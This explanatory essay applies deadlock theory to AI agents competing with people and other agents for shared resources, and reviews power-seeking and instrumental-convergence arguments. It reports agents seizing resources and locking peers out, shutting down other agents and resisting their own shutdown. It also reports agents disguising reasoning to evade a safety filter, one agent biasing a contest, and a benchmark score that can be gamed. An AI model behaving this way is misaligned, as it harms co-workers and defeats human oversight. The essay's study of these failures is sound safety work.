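# What deadlock theory suggests about resource conflicts between AI agents and people

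## What a deadlock is, and why capable agents may want resources

A deadlock is a standstill in which each member of a group holds something another member needs and waits for another to let go first, so none of them can continue. Computer scientists encountered the problem in the 1960s, when operating systems (the programs that manage a computer's resources) began to run many jobs at once and divide the machine's disks, tapes, memory and files among them. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called it the "deadly embrace".

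The theory that came out of this work describes the conditions under which such a standstill arises and several ways of dealing with it. It has a new use now that AI agents draw on the same computers, files, budgets and working hours as the people around them. A *claimant* is any program, AI agent or person that asks for, holds and releases resources. A *resource* is anything a claimant needs and cannot always have immediately, such as a file, money, electricity or an hour of a reviewer's time.

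### Two tasks and four conditions

The classic account of deadlock is *System Deadlocks* (1971), a survey by Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani. It opens with two tasks (programs in the middle of a run). Task T1 cannot continue without the disk. Task T2 controls the only channel to the disk, but is waiting for T1 to finish updating a file they share. If neither task can do anything except wait, both will wait for ever. The disk could be taken from T2 and given to T1, but T2 may be halfway through a file of its own on that disk, and its work could be wasted.

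Neither task needs more than the machine has. The problem is the order of events, which is easier to see without the details of the disk and the file. Suppose there are two resources, R1 and R2, each usable by one task at a time. T1 takes R1 and later, still holding it, needs R2. T2 takes R2 and later, still holding it, needs R1. If one task finishes before the other starts, both can finish. But if T1 takes R1 and T2 takes R2 before either gets its second resource, neither will ever finish.

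Coffman and colleagues, following Dijkstra, draw this as a diagram. The horizontal axis shows the number of instructions T1 has executed, and the vertical axis shows the number T2 has executed. The joint history of the two tasks is a path that can only move right or up, because executed instructions can't be undone. The path cannot enter two rectangles, one covering the points at which both tasks would be using R1 and the other covering the points at which both would be using R2. The rectangles form a pocket that is open below and to the left but blocked above and to the right, so a path that enters it cannot get out. The path enters the pocket when T1 holds R1 and T2 holds R2. Deadlock is then certain, although nothing looks wrong yet because both tasks are still running and may continue for some time before either asks for its second resource.

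The survey draws four conditions from this case, all of which have to hold together:

1. **Mutual exclusion.** Each task has sole use of the resources it claims.
2. **Hold and wait.** A task keeps what it already has while it waits for more. (The 1971 name was "wait for"; "hold and wait" is now the usual one.)
3. **No preemption.** Nobody can take a resource from its holder by force until the holder has finished with it.
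4. **Circular wait.** The tasks form a closed chain, in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

Each of these conditions is common when resources are shared, but some are less fixed than they look. Mutual exclusion doesn't apply to everything, since any number of tasks can read the same file as long as none of them is changing it. Some resources are also easier to preempt than others. An operating system can easily take the processor away from a task, because it only has to save a few numbers and the place the program had reached, and can restore them later. Taking away a magnetic tape may require much more work. Sometimes a resource can't be preempted only because nobody designed the system to allow it. Since deadlock requires all four conditions, a rule that prevents any one of them is enough to prevent deadlock.

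None of the four conditions for deadlock is specific to computers. Coffman and colleagues illustrate them with traffic that flows one way around the edges of a square until cars block all four corners. The resource is the patch of road under each car, which two cars cannot share. A car cannot leave its patch until the next one is free, and nothing from outside, such as a tow truck, removes it. Because the traffic runs in a ring, each car waits for the one ahead. The drivers may be patient, skilled and considerate, and they are still stuck. The survey also covers factories, where the resources a job needs can include machines, tools, people and information. In the theory, a person can therefore be a claimant, like a driver, or a resource, like a reviewer whose approval a piece of work requires.

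### Loops, and two troubles that resemble deadlock

The fourth condition is the easiest to show in a diagram. A *wait-for graph* has a point for each claimant and an arrow from each waiting claimant to the claimant it waits for. Coffman and colleagues use a similar diagram in which the points are resources and an arrow runs from each resource a task holds to each resource that task is requesting. If each resource has only one unit, a loop in either diagram means a loop in the other.

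Their survey reports that if there is one unit of each resource and the first three conditions hold, a loop in the graph is both necessary and sufficient for deadlock. A loop is sufficient because every claimant on it is waiting for another claimant on it, so none can move first. It is necessary because, without a loop, a trail of arrows from any waiting claimant can never return to a claimant it has already passed, so it must end at one that is waiting for nobody. That claimant can finish and release what it holds, the one before it on the trail can then proceed, and the same reasoning shows that the rest can finish too. This assumes, as the theory does throughout, that a claimant with everything it needs will finish and release its resources.

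When a resource has several interchangeable units, a loop is still necessary for deadlock but no longer sufficient. Suppose an office has one test machine and two reviewers, either of whom will do. Claimant A has one reviewer and is waiting for the machine, while claimant B has the machine and is waiting for a reviewer, so A and B form a loop. Claimant C has the other reviewer and needs nothing more. When C finishes, that reviewer goes to B. When B finishes, the machine goes to A, so A and B were delayed but not deadlocked.

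*Livelock* and *starvation* also keep claimants from making progress. In a livelock, the claimants keep acting but undo each other's work, so none of them gets anywhere. Oracle's Java tutorials compare this to two people who try to let each other pass in a corridor but keep stepping to the same side. In starvation, one claimant waits indefinitely while others get what they need, typically because another claimant keeps a shared resource busy for long stretches.

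### Three remedies and what each must know

Coffman and colleagues sort the three main ways of dealing with deadlock by how much someone must know about future needs. *Prevention* uses rules that make one of the four conditions impossible, such as a rule that every claimant must take resources in the same fixed order. Whoever enforces such a rule need not know what any claimant will ask for later, though under some rules the claimants must know more themselves. For example, a claimant that must request everything at the start has to know its own needs by then. *Avoidance* leaves the four conditions possible but grants each request only if everyone could still finish afterwards. Checking this requires knowing in advance at least the largest amount of each resource that each claimant will ever need and, in the most demanding version, the whole sequence of its needs. *Detection* requires no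 forecast. The system lets deadlocks happen, finds them by checking who holds what and who is requesting what, and breaks them by ending a task or by *preemption*, which means taking a resource from its holder before the holder has finished with it. To preempt sensibly, the system also needs an estimate of how much disruption each removal would cause.

In their survey, Coffman and colleagues preferred prevention wherever its constraints were bearable. They were judging the machines of the time, on which deadlock was rare and usually involved only a few resources, and they conceded that nobody had good measurements of how much overhead avoidance or detection added in practice. They also conceded that deadlock had so far been little more than an isolated debugging problem, but expected that to change as more users shared more expensive resources.

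### Claimants with goals

AI agents are new claimants on resources, and they differ in kind from the tasks of 1971. An AI agent here means a language model that uses tools over many steps, often for one user. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual design as a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model of the sort behind a chatbot) inside a loop that observes its surroundings, plans, calls tools, updates a memory and checks the outcome. The tools are ordinary software, such as a browser, a code runner or a company's ticketing system.

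Definitions of "agent" vary a good deal in borderline cases. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used four working tests instead of choosing one definition. A system had to do most of a task without continuous input from its user; pursue a high-level objective, which in practice meant reliably making at least three tool calls on its own; change things in its environment, beyond conversing; and handle loosely specified instructions across a range of related tasks. They add that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and don't imply humanlike intention or consciousness. "Goal" and "want" are best read the same way.

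*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, whether human or AI. In its example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot calls on a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user. The person may then be waiting for the chatbot while the chatbot waits for the medical agent, and a wait-for graph can include all three.

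An agent differs from an older task in where its requests come from. A task on an early operating system requested a tape drive because an instruction in its code called for one. Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of a high-level objective, which doesn't specify which resources the work requires or how much of each would be enough. The agent has to work that out as it goes, and more resources may always look useful.

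The suspicion that almost any agent would find more resources useful predates current AI systems. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. Omohundro's talk on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot cannot play chess while switched off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets it be switched off, and a capable enough robot will act to prevent this. Space, time, matter and free energy help with nearly every goal, so the robot will try to get those too, and its goal gives no weight to anyone who loses out as a result.

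The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*, and a more careful form. His thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that some means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is one that an agent has for its own sake. An agent that places no final value on its own survival may still have a reason to survive, because it can usually do more for a future-oriented goal if it still exists. Bostrom makes a similar case for resources, even when the goal sounds modest. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, as long as doing so did not mean giving up anything it valued.

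Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His thesis mainly concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, a system that reasons about means and ends far better than any human. An agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily may find them not worth the effort, and so may an agent among rivals of similar power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares later put the argument into a mathematical model, which the Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog* summarises.

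Even in this qualified form, the thesis bears on the conditions for deadlock. An agent that fits Bostrom's description would have a reason to keep what it holds while it waits for more, to resist anyone who tried to take a resource back, and possibly to ask for more than its task requires. A task in the 1971 survey has no such reasons. It stops when the operating system takes away its processor, and it releases its resources when it finishes. Coffman and colleagues could therefore treat preemption as a question of whether the resource and the system's design allow it and how much work would be lost, without considering whether the holder would resist. Which parts of a theory built for programs without goals still hold when a claimant has them?

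## Deciding whether a conflict is a deadlock

A conflict is a deadlock only if it meets all four conditions. A remedy for deadlock may do nothing for other conflicts or make them worse. Diagnosis matters more with AI agents than it did with the computing tasks of 1971, because an agent that cannot proceed may act on its own guess about the cause.

### A procedure

1. **List the claimants and the resources.** Include people, and resources that are easy to overlook, such as the number of requests per minute that an outside service accepts. Note how many interchangeable units of each there are.
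2. **Record who holds what and who is waiting for what.** Draw the result as a wait-for graph.
3. **Test each condition.** Does each contested resource admit only one user at a time? Does each claimant keep what it has while it waits? Is it true that nobody can take a resource from its holder? Do the arrows lead back to where they started?
4. **Name the conflict.** If there is one unit of each resource, four yeses mean a deadlock. If there are several units, check also whether a claimant outside the loop will finish and free one. A single no means that the conflict is something else.

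The question about taking resources away needs the most care when a claimant is an agent. In the 1971 version of the condition, nobody can remove a resource until its holder has used it to completion. In *Deadlocks*, lecture notes from the University of Illinois Chicago, the holder keeps the resource until it releases it voluntarily. The two versions are equivalent for a conventional task, which releases its resources when it finishes. They can differ for an agent, which might keep its resources after finishing or never consider itself finished.

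Whether a conflict is a deadlock also depends on what the claimants can do, which may be more than anyone meant to allow. An agent with administrator rights on a shared machine can take almost anything on it, regardless of the team's rules.

### The test server and the database lock

Suppose a developer has reserved a company's only test server to try out a new checkout page. To finish, the developer must also change the orders table in a shared database, which requires a lock that lets only one person or program change the table at a time. An AI agent holds the lock because it is reorganising the table, and it will not release the lock until it has tried the new layout on the test server.

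The developer and the agent are waiting for each other. Only one of them can use the server at a time, and only one can hold the lock. Each keeps what it has while waiting, and neither can take what the other has. This is a deadlock, even though either of them could have finished without trouble by starting an hour earlier.

If the test server can run both jobs side by side, the agent can try its layout, finish and release the lock, and the developer loses a few minutes. Letting both change the table at once would also end the waiting, but one might then overwrite the other's work without either noticing. Such a lost update is arguably worse than a deadlock, which people soon notice.

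The hold-and-wait condition no longer applies if the agent has to release the lock before it requests the server. The developer then takes the lock, finishes and frees both resources, and the agent goes next. But if both give way and then retry at the same time, they can end up in a livelock, repeating this for hours.

If the "no preemption" condition is removed, the result depends on who gains the power to take resources. If a database administrator can cancel the agent's lock, the standstill ends, but the agent loses whatever work it had half done. If the agent itself has administrator rights and removes the developer from the server, the standstill also ends, but by *seizure*, in which one claimant takes a resource from another without a decision by anyone entitled to make it. A developer with the same rights can take the server back, and if the two keep doing this, the result is again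 a livelock.

Finally, suppose the agent is slow but doesn't need the test server. The developer is waiting for the agent, but the agent isn't waiting for anybody, so there is no loop. In the theory, a holder that waits for nobody finishes and the queue moves on. But an agent instructed to "keep the orders table well organised" has no point at which it is done. It might never release the lock, and the developer would starve even without a loop. A graph without a loop is therefore reassuring only if the claimants that wait for nobody will finish, and with agents somebody has to check that.

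### Conflicts that resemble deadlock

| Conflict | Sign | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scarcity | Someone goes short in whatever order the claimants take their turns | Add supply, reduce demand or decide who goes without |
| Starvation | One claimant keeps waiting while others come and go, or while one holder never finishes | Raise a claimant's priority the longer it waits; limit how long anyone may hold |
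| Livelock | Plenty of activity, but the same changes keep recurring and nothing gets finished | Make the claimants behave differently, for example with a fixed priority or pauses of random length |
| Congestion | Requests multiply while completed work dwindles | Limit how often each claimant may ask |
| Seizure | A holder loses a resource that it did not release and that nobody in charge reassigned | Narrow the claimants' permissions; separate their workspaces |
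| Stale read | A claimant acts on something that changed after it looked | Check again immediately before acting |
| Lost update | Two claimants report success but only one change survives | Use a lock, or reject a change made to an old version |

Scarcity is easy to mistake for deadlock because in both cases someone lacks a resource they need. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether all the claimants could finish if they took turns, each with full use of every resource during its turn. If they could, the problem is the order of events rather than scarcity. Taking turns often works for a server or a lock because it can be reused. Money is used up, so if two agents share a budget of $100 and each needs to spend $60, one of them will fail in any order.

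Ruling out deadlock does not establish that anyone is getting anything done. Researchers now test groups of AI agents on Dijkstra's puzzle of the dining philosophers, in which the philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. In the usual deadlock, which *DPBench* (2026) describes for a table of five, every philosopher holds exactly one fork. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) puts a language model in each seat, with tools for picking up and putting down either fork, eating and thinking. It scores a run with this formula:

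reward = 1.0 × N + 0.5 × T − 0.3 × F − 0.1 × I

N is 1 if the run ends without a deadlock and 0 if it ends in one. T measures throughput, F is the variance in the number of meals each philosopher eats, and I is a penalty for idling. If nobody eats, T and F are zero, so a run that avoids deadlock and the idling penalty scores 1.0 without a single meal. Agents could in principle achieve this by picking up forks and putting them down again until the run ended. Anyone monitoring shared resources has the same problem and needs to count finished work as well as deadlocks.

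### Acting on old information

Some conflicts involve no waiting. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures people blame on poor communication between agents are failures of concurrency control, the methods databases use to let several parties read and change the same data at once. In their example of a *stale read*, agent A reads a file of shared functions, and while it is writing code that uses one of them, agent B renames that function. Each agent has done its job correctly, but the program no longer runs. In a *lost update*, two agents start from the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the file, and whichever saves last overwrites the other's change. Instructions can also go stale, as when one agent sends out a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third has already started on the original plan.

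Ordinary programs have these problems too, but agents are more exposed to them because they can spend seconds or minutes reasoning before a simple tool call that takes milliseconds. By the time an agent acts, other agents may have made several changes to what it read.

The classic protection is a lock, which the agent would have to hold while it reasons. Everyone else who needs the file then has to wait, and Yang and colleagues note that locks can also cause deadlocks. In the earlier example, the developer and the agent were stuck because someone had sensibly locked the orders table to prevent lost updates. The main alternative is to let each agent work on its own copy and check for conflicts when the copies are merged. Nobody has to wait, but an agent may reason for several minutes and then have to discard the result.

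Yang and colleagues think the better approach depends on how often conflicts occur and how easily someone can check for them. They cite results from CAID, a system for teams of coding agents. It scored 63.3% when each agent had a separate workspace and the system checked the work on merging, against 55.5% when the agents shared a workspace. A single agent scored 57.2%, slightly better than the team that shared a workspace without these controls.

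Their evidence is weaker on how common such failures are. They trace "inter-agent misalignment", which accounts for 36.9% of failures in one collection, to stale reads and inconsistent data. That is their interpretation, and agents can also become misaligned because one has misunderstood another. They limit the argument to systems in which agents share something that can change while the agents reason.

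Agents can also avoid these conflicts by working on separate resources. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which swarms of up to 80 Claude agents spent 12 hours building a computer game from shared code. In the largest swarms, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. The changes often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got its changes merged. Dividing up the files works well against lost updates, but it gives up much of the benefit of having agents work together.

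### Three agents and one program

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Its researchers started three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). They told each copy to convert a program on a fourth, shared machine from Python into another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model.

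With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other and protect their own work by shutting down competing programs, locking each other out of the machine and disguising what they were running. Their methods grew more aggressive as the conflict went on. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out. In its reasoning, it weighed the harm this could do to "real colleagues" against an endless cycle of replacements that would leave the program unusable.

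Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In a settlement by *force*, an agent locked the others out. In one by *passivity*, all but one agent refused to continue. In a *truce*, all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes did not settle.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were never resolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents cleaned up the hostile code and left notes in the shared files, apologising, explaining that their instructions conflicted and asking for a person to step in.

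The 98% covers only how the episodes ended, and the agents sometimes behaved differently earlier on. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, locking the others out, and the agents reached a truce only later. Anthropic says that Mythos-class models often lock the others out before resolving anything constructively, and concludes that being better at carrying out tasks does not necessarily make models better at coordinating.

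None of this was a deadlock. Three agents each wanted the live program in a different language, and only one version could run at a time, so there was mutual exclusion. But the "no preemption" condition failed completely, because the agents had enough control over the shared machine to replace each other's work without waiting for another to let go. The usual circular wait was also missing, because whichever agent had its version running needed nothing further from the others. The agents were in a livelock while they kept replacing each other's versions, and the conflict became a seizure when one of them shut the others out. The unsettled episodes were probably livelocks that were still going when the four hours ended.

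Preemption rules out deadlock, but it seems safer to give the power to preempt to a person or system that is not competing for the resource. The claimants in this experiment could take resources from each other, and they fought. If none of them had been able to remove another's work, the first to finish would have kept its place and the others would have had to ask someone.

The set-up was artificial in some ways. All three agents were copies of one model and did not initially know about each other, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more because their backgrounds will differ. But in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026), a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that as training makes agents more eager to complete their tasks, increasingly subtle mistakes could set off surprising conflicts, even between agents that are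 supposed to be cooperating.

Something close to that had already happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a group of Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems. A fault in the software that launched them started some of the agents in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests to an outside service. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and took steps to avoid being shut down themselves.

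These agents had no opposed goals, because solving a mathematics problem doesn't require another agent to fail. They also misdiagnosed the conflict. Some believed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and killing their processes, so they disguised their wording. Listing the claimants and resources would have pointed to the shared folder as the cause. Separate folders would probably have prevented the fight, which was the only one of its kind that Anthropic found in the internal traffic it monitored.

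### A queue that nobody could use

In another experiment in Anthropic's August report, researchers asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon flooded the system with small programs that requested a place 30 times a second, rather than reaching a standstill or fighting. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

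This was congestion rather than deadlock. It did not depend on any agent holding something that another needed, so there was no loop to find and no holder to preempt. Each agent had a reason to ask more often, but when they all did, asking became almost useless. Limiting the rate of requests would address this directly. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate.

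Anthropic attributes failures like this to how similarly copies of a model behave. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their branch of the code the same name. Similarity also makes livelock harder to escape. The two people blocking each other in the corridor will eventually fall out of step by chance, but copies of one model in the same situation are less likely to, and may need a rule that treats them differently.

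### Can incompatible goals produce a deadlock?

Deadlock theory is about timing, and the developer and the agent with the lock could both have finished if one had gone first. The migration experiment is a harder case because its three agents had three target languages, and it is less clear that any schedule would have helped them.

Suppose the three agents had taken turns. The first converts the program into Rust, reports success and leaves. The second then converts it into TypeScript, and the third into Go. If each agent's job was to carry out a conversion once, all three have succeeded, and the conflict was only about timing. If each agent's job was to make sure the program ended up in its assigned language, only the last has succeeded, and no order of turns can satisfy more than one. "Migrate this program" can mean either, but Anthropic's agents behaved as though it meant the second, since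 they defended their own versions against replacement.

Claimants with incompatible goals can still be in a deadlock. Suppose the Rust agent holds the only machine that can build the program and needs the password to deploy it. The Go agent holds the password and needs the machine, and neither can take what the other holds. All four conditions for deadlock are met. But ending this deadlock achieves less than in the earlier example, where the developer and the agent would both have finished eventually. Here, either one agent finishes and the other fails, or the other replaces the first one's work and the conflict starts again.

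The underlying disagreement is closer to plain scarcity, because each agent has a permanent claim on the language of the live program, and there is only one live program. The remedies for scarcity therefore apply. The company could run three versions of the program, if it has a use for them. Otherwise, somebody has to withdraw two of the instructions.

In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents made that decision themselves by holding a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but were likely to favour Rust. The losing agents conceded gracefully. Such an agreement counts as a truce under Anthropic's definition, but the agents had settled the matter among themselves, and two of the three instructions went unfulfilled.

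Yang and colleagues take up a dispute over whether sufficiently capable models could resolve conflicts without formal controls. They think not, partly because negotiation uses up computing budget and partly because nobody can audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The 98% truce rate is some evidence against their view, since Mythos 5 nearly always reached a settlement. The contest supports their worry about auditing, because an observer who saw only the agreed result would not have known how one contestant had approached the choice of measures. When instructions truly conflict, explaining the clash and asking for a person, as some agents did, is the better remedy, provided that the person has the authority to withdraw an instruction.

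## Judging how far an agent will seek and keep resources

Any scheme for handling deadlock relies on the claimants behaving in certain ways, and when a claimant is an AI agent, somebody has to check that it will. Instrumental convergence is a general forecast of how agents will treat resources. Researchers have tried to prove versions of this forecast but have proved only narrower claims.

### Using up a region the agent does not care about

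Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine a universe divided into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use resources up or produce new ones. The agent's *utility*, a number for how well an outcome serves its goal, is the sum of what it assigns to the final state of each region:

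U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent finds the plan with the highest total and carries it out. It is *indifferent* to a region if the region adds the same amount to the total whatever its state.

The theorems also rely on the idea of a *cheap lunch*, a plan within one region that gives back the resources it uses and yields some extra. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later generate more than that. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and let u be the most utility it can get elsewhere without taking anything from that region. If a cheap lunch there needs only resources the agent can spare, and would supply what it needs to do better than u, then every optimal plan takes something from the region. This is because the agent loses nothing it values by taking the resources and can use them to get a better result elsewhere, so a plan that leaves the region alone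 cannot be the best one.

The result also holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region. If the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the extra resources only need to raise its utility elsewhere by more than Δ. Suppose an agent scores one point for each report it finishes, and can finish 10 alone or 12 with a colleague's idle server. If it doesn't care what happens to the server, it will use it. If disturbing the colleague could lower its score by at most one point, it will still use the server, because it gains two points from the extra reports. If the disturbance could lower its score by three points, the theorem no longer determines whether it will use the server.

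The theorems show only that the agent takes something, possibly very little. In a toy example called the Bit Universe, the agent can use nearly all of a region. Each region is a row of m bits. The agent can permanently burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, to which it is indifferent. If the other regions start with a total of at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all the bits in that one region, or all but one.

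An agent may also interfere with a region it cares about. If it gives some weight to the last region, it will set that region's bits to 1 or burn them, whatever the people living there wanted.

In this model, the agent trades with others only while trade brings it more than force would. But the model has only one planner, and anyone else is part of a region whose responses the agent can predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave competition between similarly powerful agents for later work. The basic case of deadlock, in which two claimants each hold what the other needs, is therefore largely outside the model. They also concede that no real system could always find the best plan, as the agent in their model does.

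### Why most goals favour keeping options open

A second set of theorems concerns the best behaviour for most of the goals an agent might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for finite *Markov decision processes*. These are sets of states linked by actions, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the odds of each possible next state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

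There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They say a tendency holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many rearrangements fit the tendency as go against it.

A small example shows why keeping more options open is usually best. An agent at a fork can turn left to place A, or turn right and then choose between B and C. It must stay for ever in the place it chooses, and only its long-run average reward matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three places in six ways. Turning left is best only in the two where A gets the 3, and turning right is best in the other four. Whenever turning left is better, swapping A's reward with B's makes turning right better, and the general proof uses the same symmetry.

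Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of 99 other states, and all 100 have different rewards, shutdown is best in only one of every 100 ways of assigning those rewards. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many such environments.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the *power* of a state as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state that lets the agent choose between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. Moving to a more powerful state isn't always the better choice. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the route to a state with a power of 3/4, rather than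 2/3, has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal, because it is a detour for most goals.

The paper conjectures in its discussion that optimal policies would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but its theorems prove nothing about stockpiling. Applied to a shared server, they imply that an agent has a reason to avoid losing access permanently, which is much weaker than a reason to collect servers.

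### Objections and replies

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them, which Bostrom's thesis does not distinguish. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people set out to make a billion, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources.

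Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices the agent would prefer. In a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer any one action as any other. In other decisions, there are biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards choices that allow more choices later, and often towards keeping one's present desires. There is no general bias towards acquiring resources.

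The bias towards options that leave more choices for later can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires will usually prefer to play, because playing leads to more possible futures.

The disagreement depends largely on what an agent can care about. Gallow allows it to care about how an outcome comes about, so an agent with random desires might as easily dislike taking a colleague's server as like it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent cares only about the final state of each region. Neither assumption seems quite right for a trained agent. Training that rewards finished tasks pushes a model towards caring about results, while training that penalises certain methods may give it an aversion to them. To find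 out which effect is stronger, we have to study particular models instead of reasoning about agents with random desires.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to prefer the first. If the first is better in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly is, almost any agent will choose it and accept some risk to get it.

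But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict all of them. In an example with four possible outcomes, position X lets the agent rule out any one and makes the other three equally likely. Position Y lets it give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers X, which makes a perfect outcome certain, while Y offers only a 5/6 chance. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless prefers Y, which offers a 1/2 chance of the perfect outcome, against 1/3 under X. So nobody can tell which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

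For this reason, Tarsney expects the thesis to predict most about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world of many competing parties, where grabbing power is risky and has other serious drawbacks. An office where agents share servers is much closer to the second case.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to using such theorems to forecast catastrophe. Showing that power would serve many goals doesn't show that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will do so however much that harms others. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank. Thorstad adds that designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and that resources would flow into the human region if they gave it a high weight. This is a fair objection to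 reading the example as a prediction, but the example partly answers it. The agent remakes even regions it values, so a high weight protects a resource's holder only if the agent values what the holder wants.

A separate difficulty is that the theorems concern optimal policies, and trained models rarely have one. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, and Turner, on the personal website turntrout, later called the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame". There are two replies:

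- *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with *retargetability*, which means roughly that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the system towards different outcomes. Many ways of making decisions have this property without being optimal.
- Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown when it meets that choice in a new situation.

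Both replies only partly close the gap. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one of the goals that fit its training. Thorstad warns against confusing the quantity that training rewards with a model's internal goal, if it has a single one.

Philosophers have also questioned the reasoning behind the thesis. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This matters for shared resources because one way people can free what an agent holds is by withdrawing its instruction. If the argument is right, an agent can accept a new instruction without being irrational.

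### What the thesis predicts for each condition

Mutual exclusion usually comes from the resource itself, whatever the agent's goal. But an agent can make a shareable resource exclusive, for example by locking everyone else out of a machine that could have run all their jobs. Tarsney points out that having power need not mean taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whoever spoke up, each of them has complete power over the toppings. When claimants want different things and won't defer, one gains control partly by taking it from the others. The thesis therefore predicts that agents will tend to seek exclusive use mainly where goals conflict or a shared limit is tight.

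The thesis's prediction is firmest for hold and wait, as long as the agent loses nothing by holding. The agent then has a reason to keep a lock that may be useful later, and little reason to release it. If the agent pays for the lock by the hour, or will soon need a favour from the person waiting, keeping it becomes a trade-off and the thesis no longer clearly predicts what the agent will do.

The result about shutdown applies only indirectly to the "no preemption" condition, because shutdown ends all of an agent's options at once, while losing one server ends far fewer. The agent should therefore have less reason to resist losing a server, and less still if it expects to get the server back with its work intact. Whether models actually resist being stopped is a separate, empirical question.

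The fourth condition, circular wait, shows the main difference between agents and programs. People can often work out the most resources a program will ever claim by reading its code. An agent chooses its claims as it goes, and the thesis gives no maximum. The more open claims each agent has, the more ways a circular wait can form.

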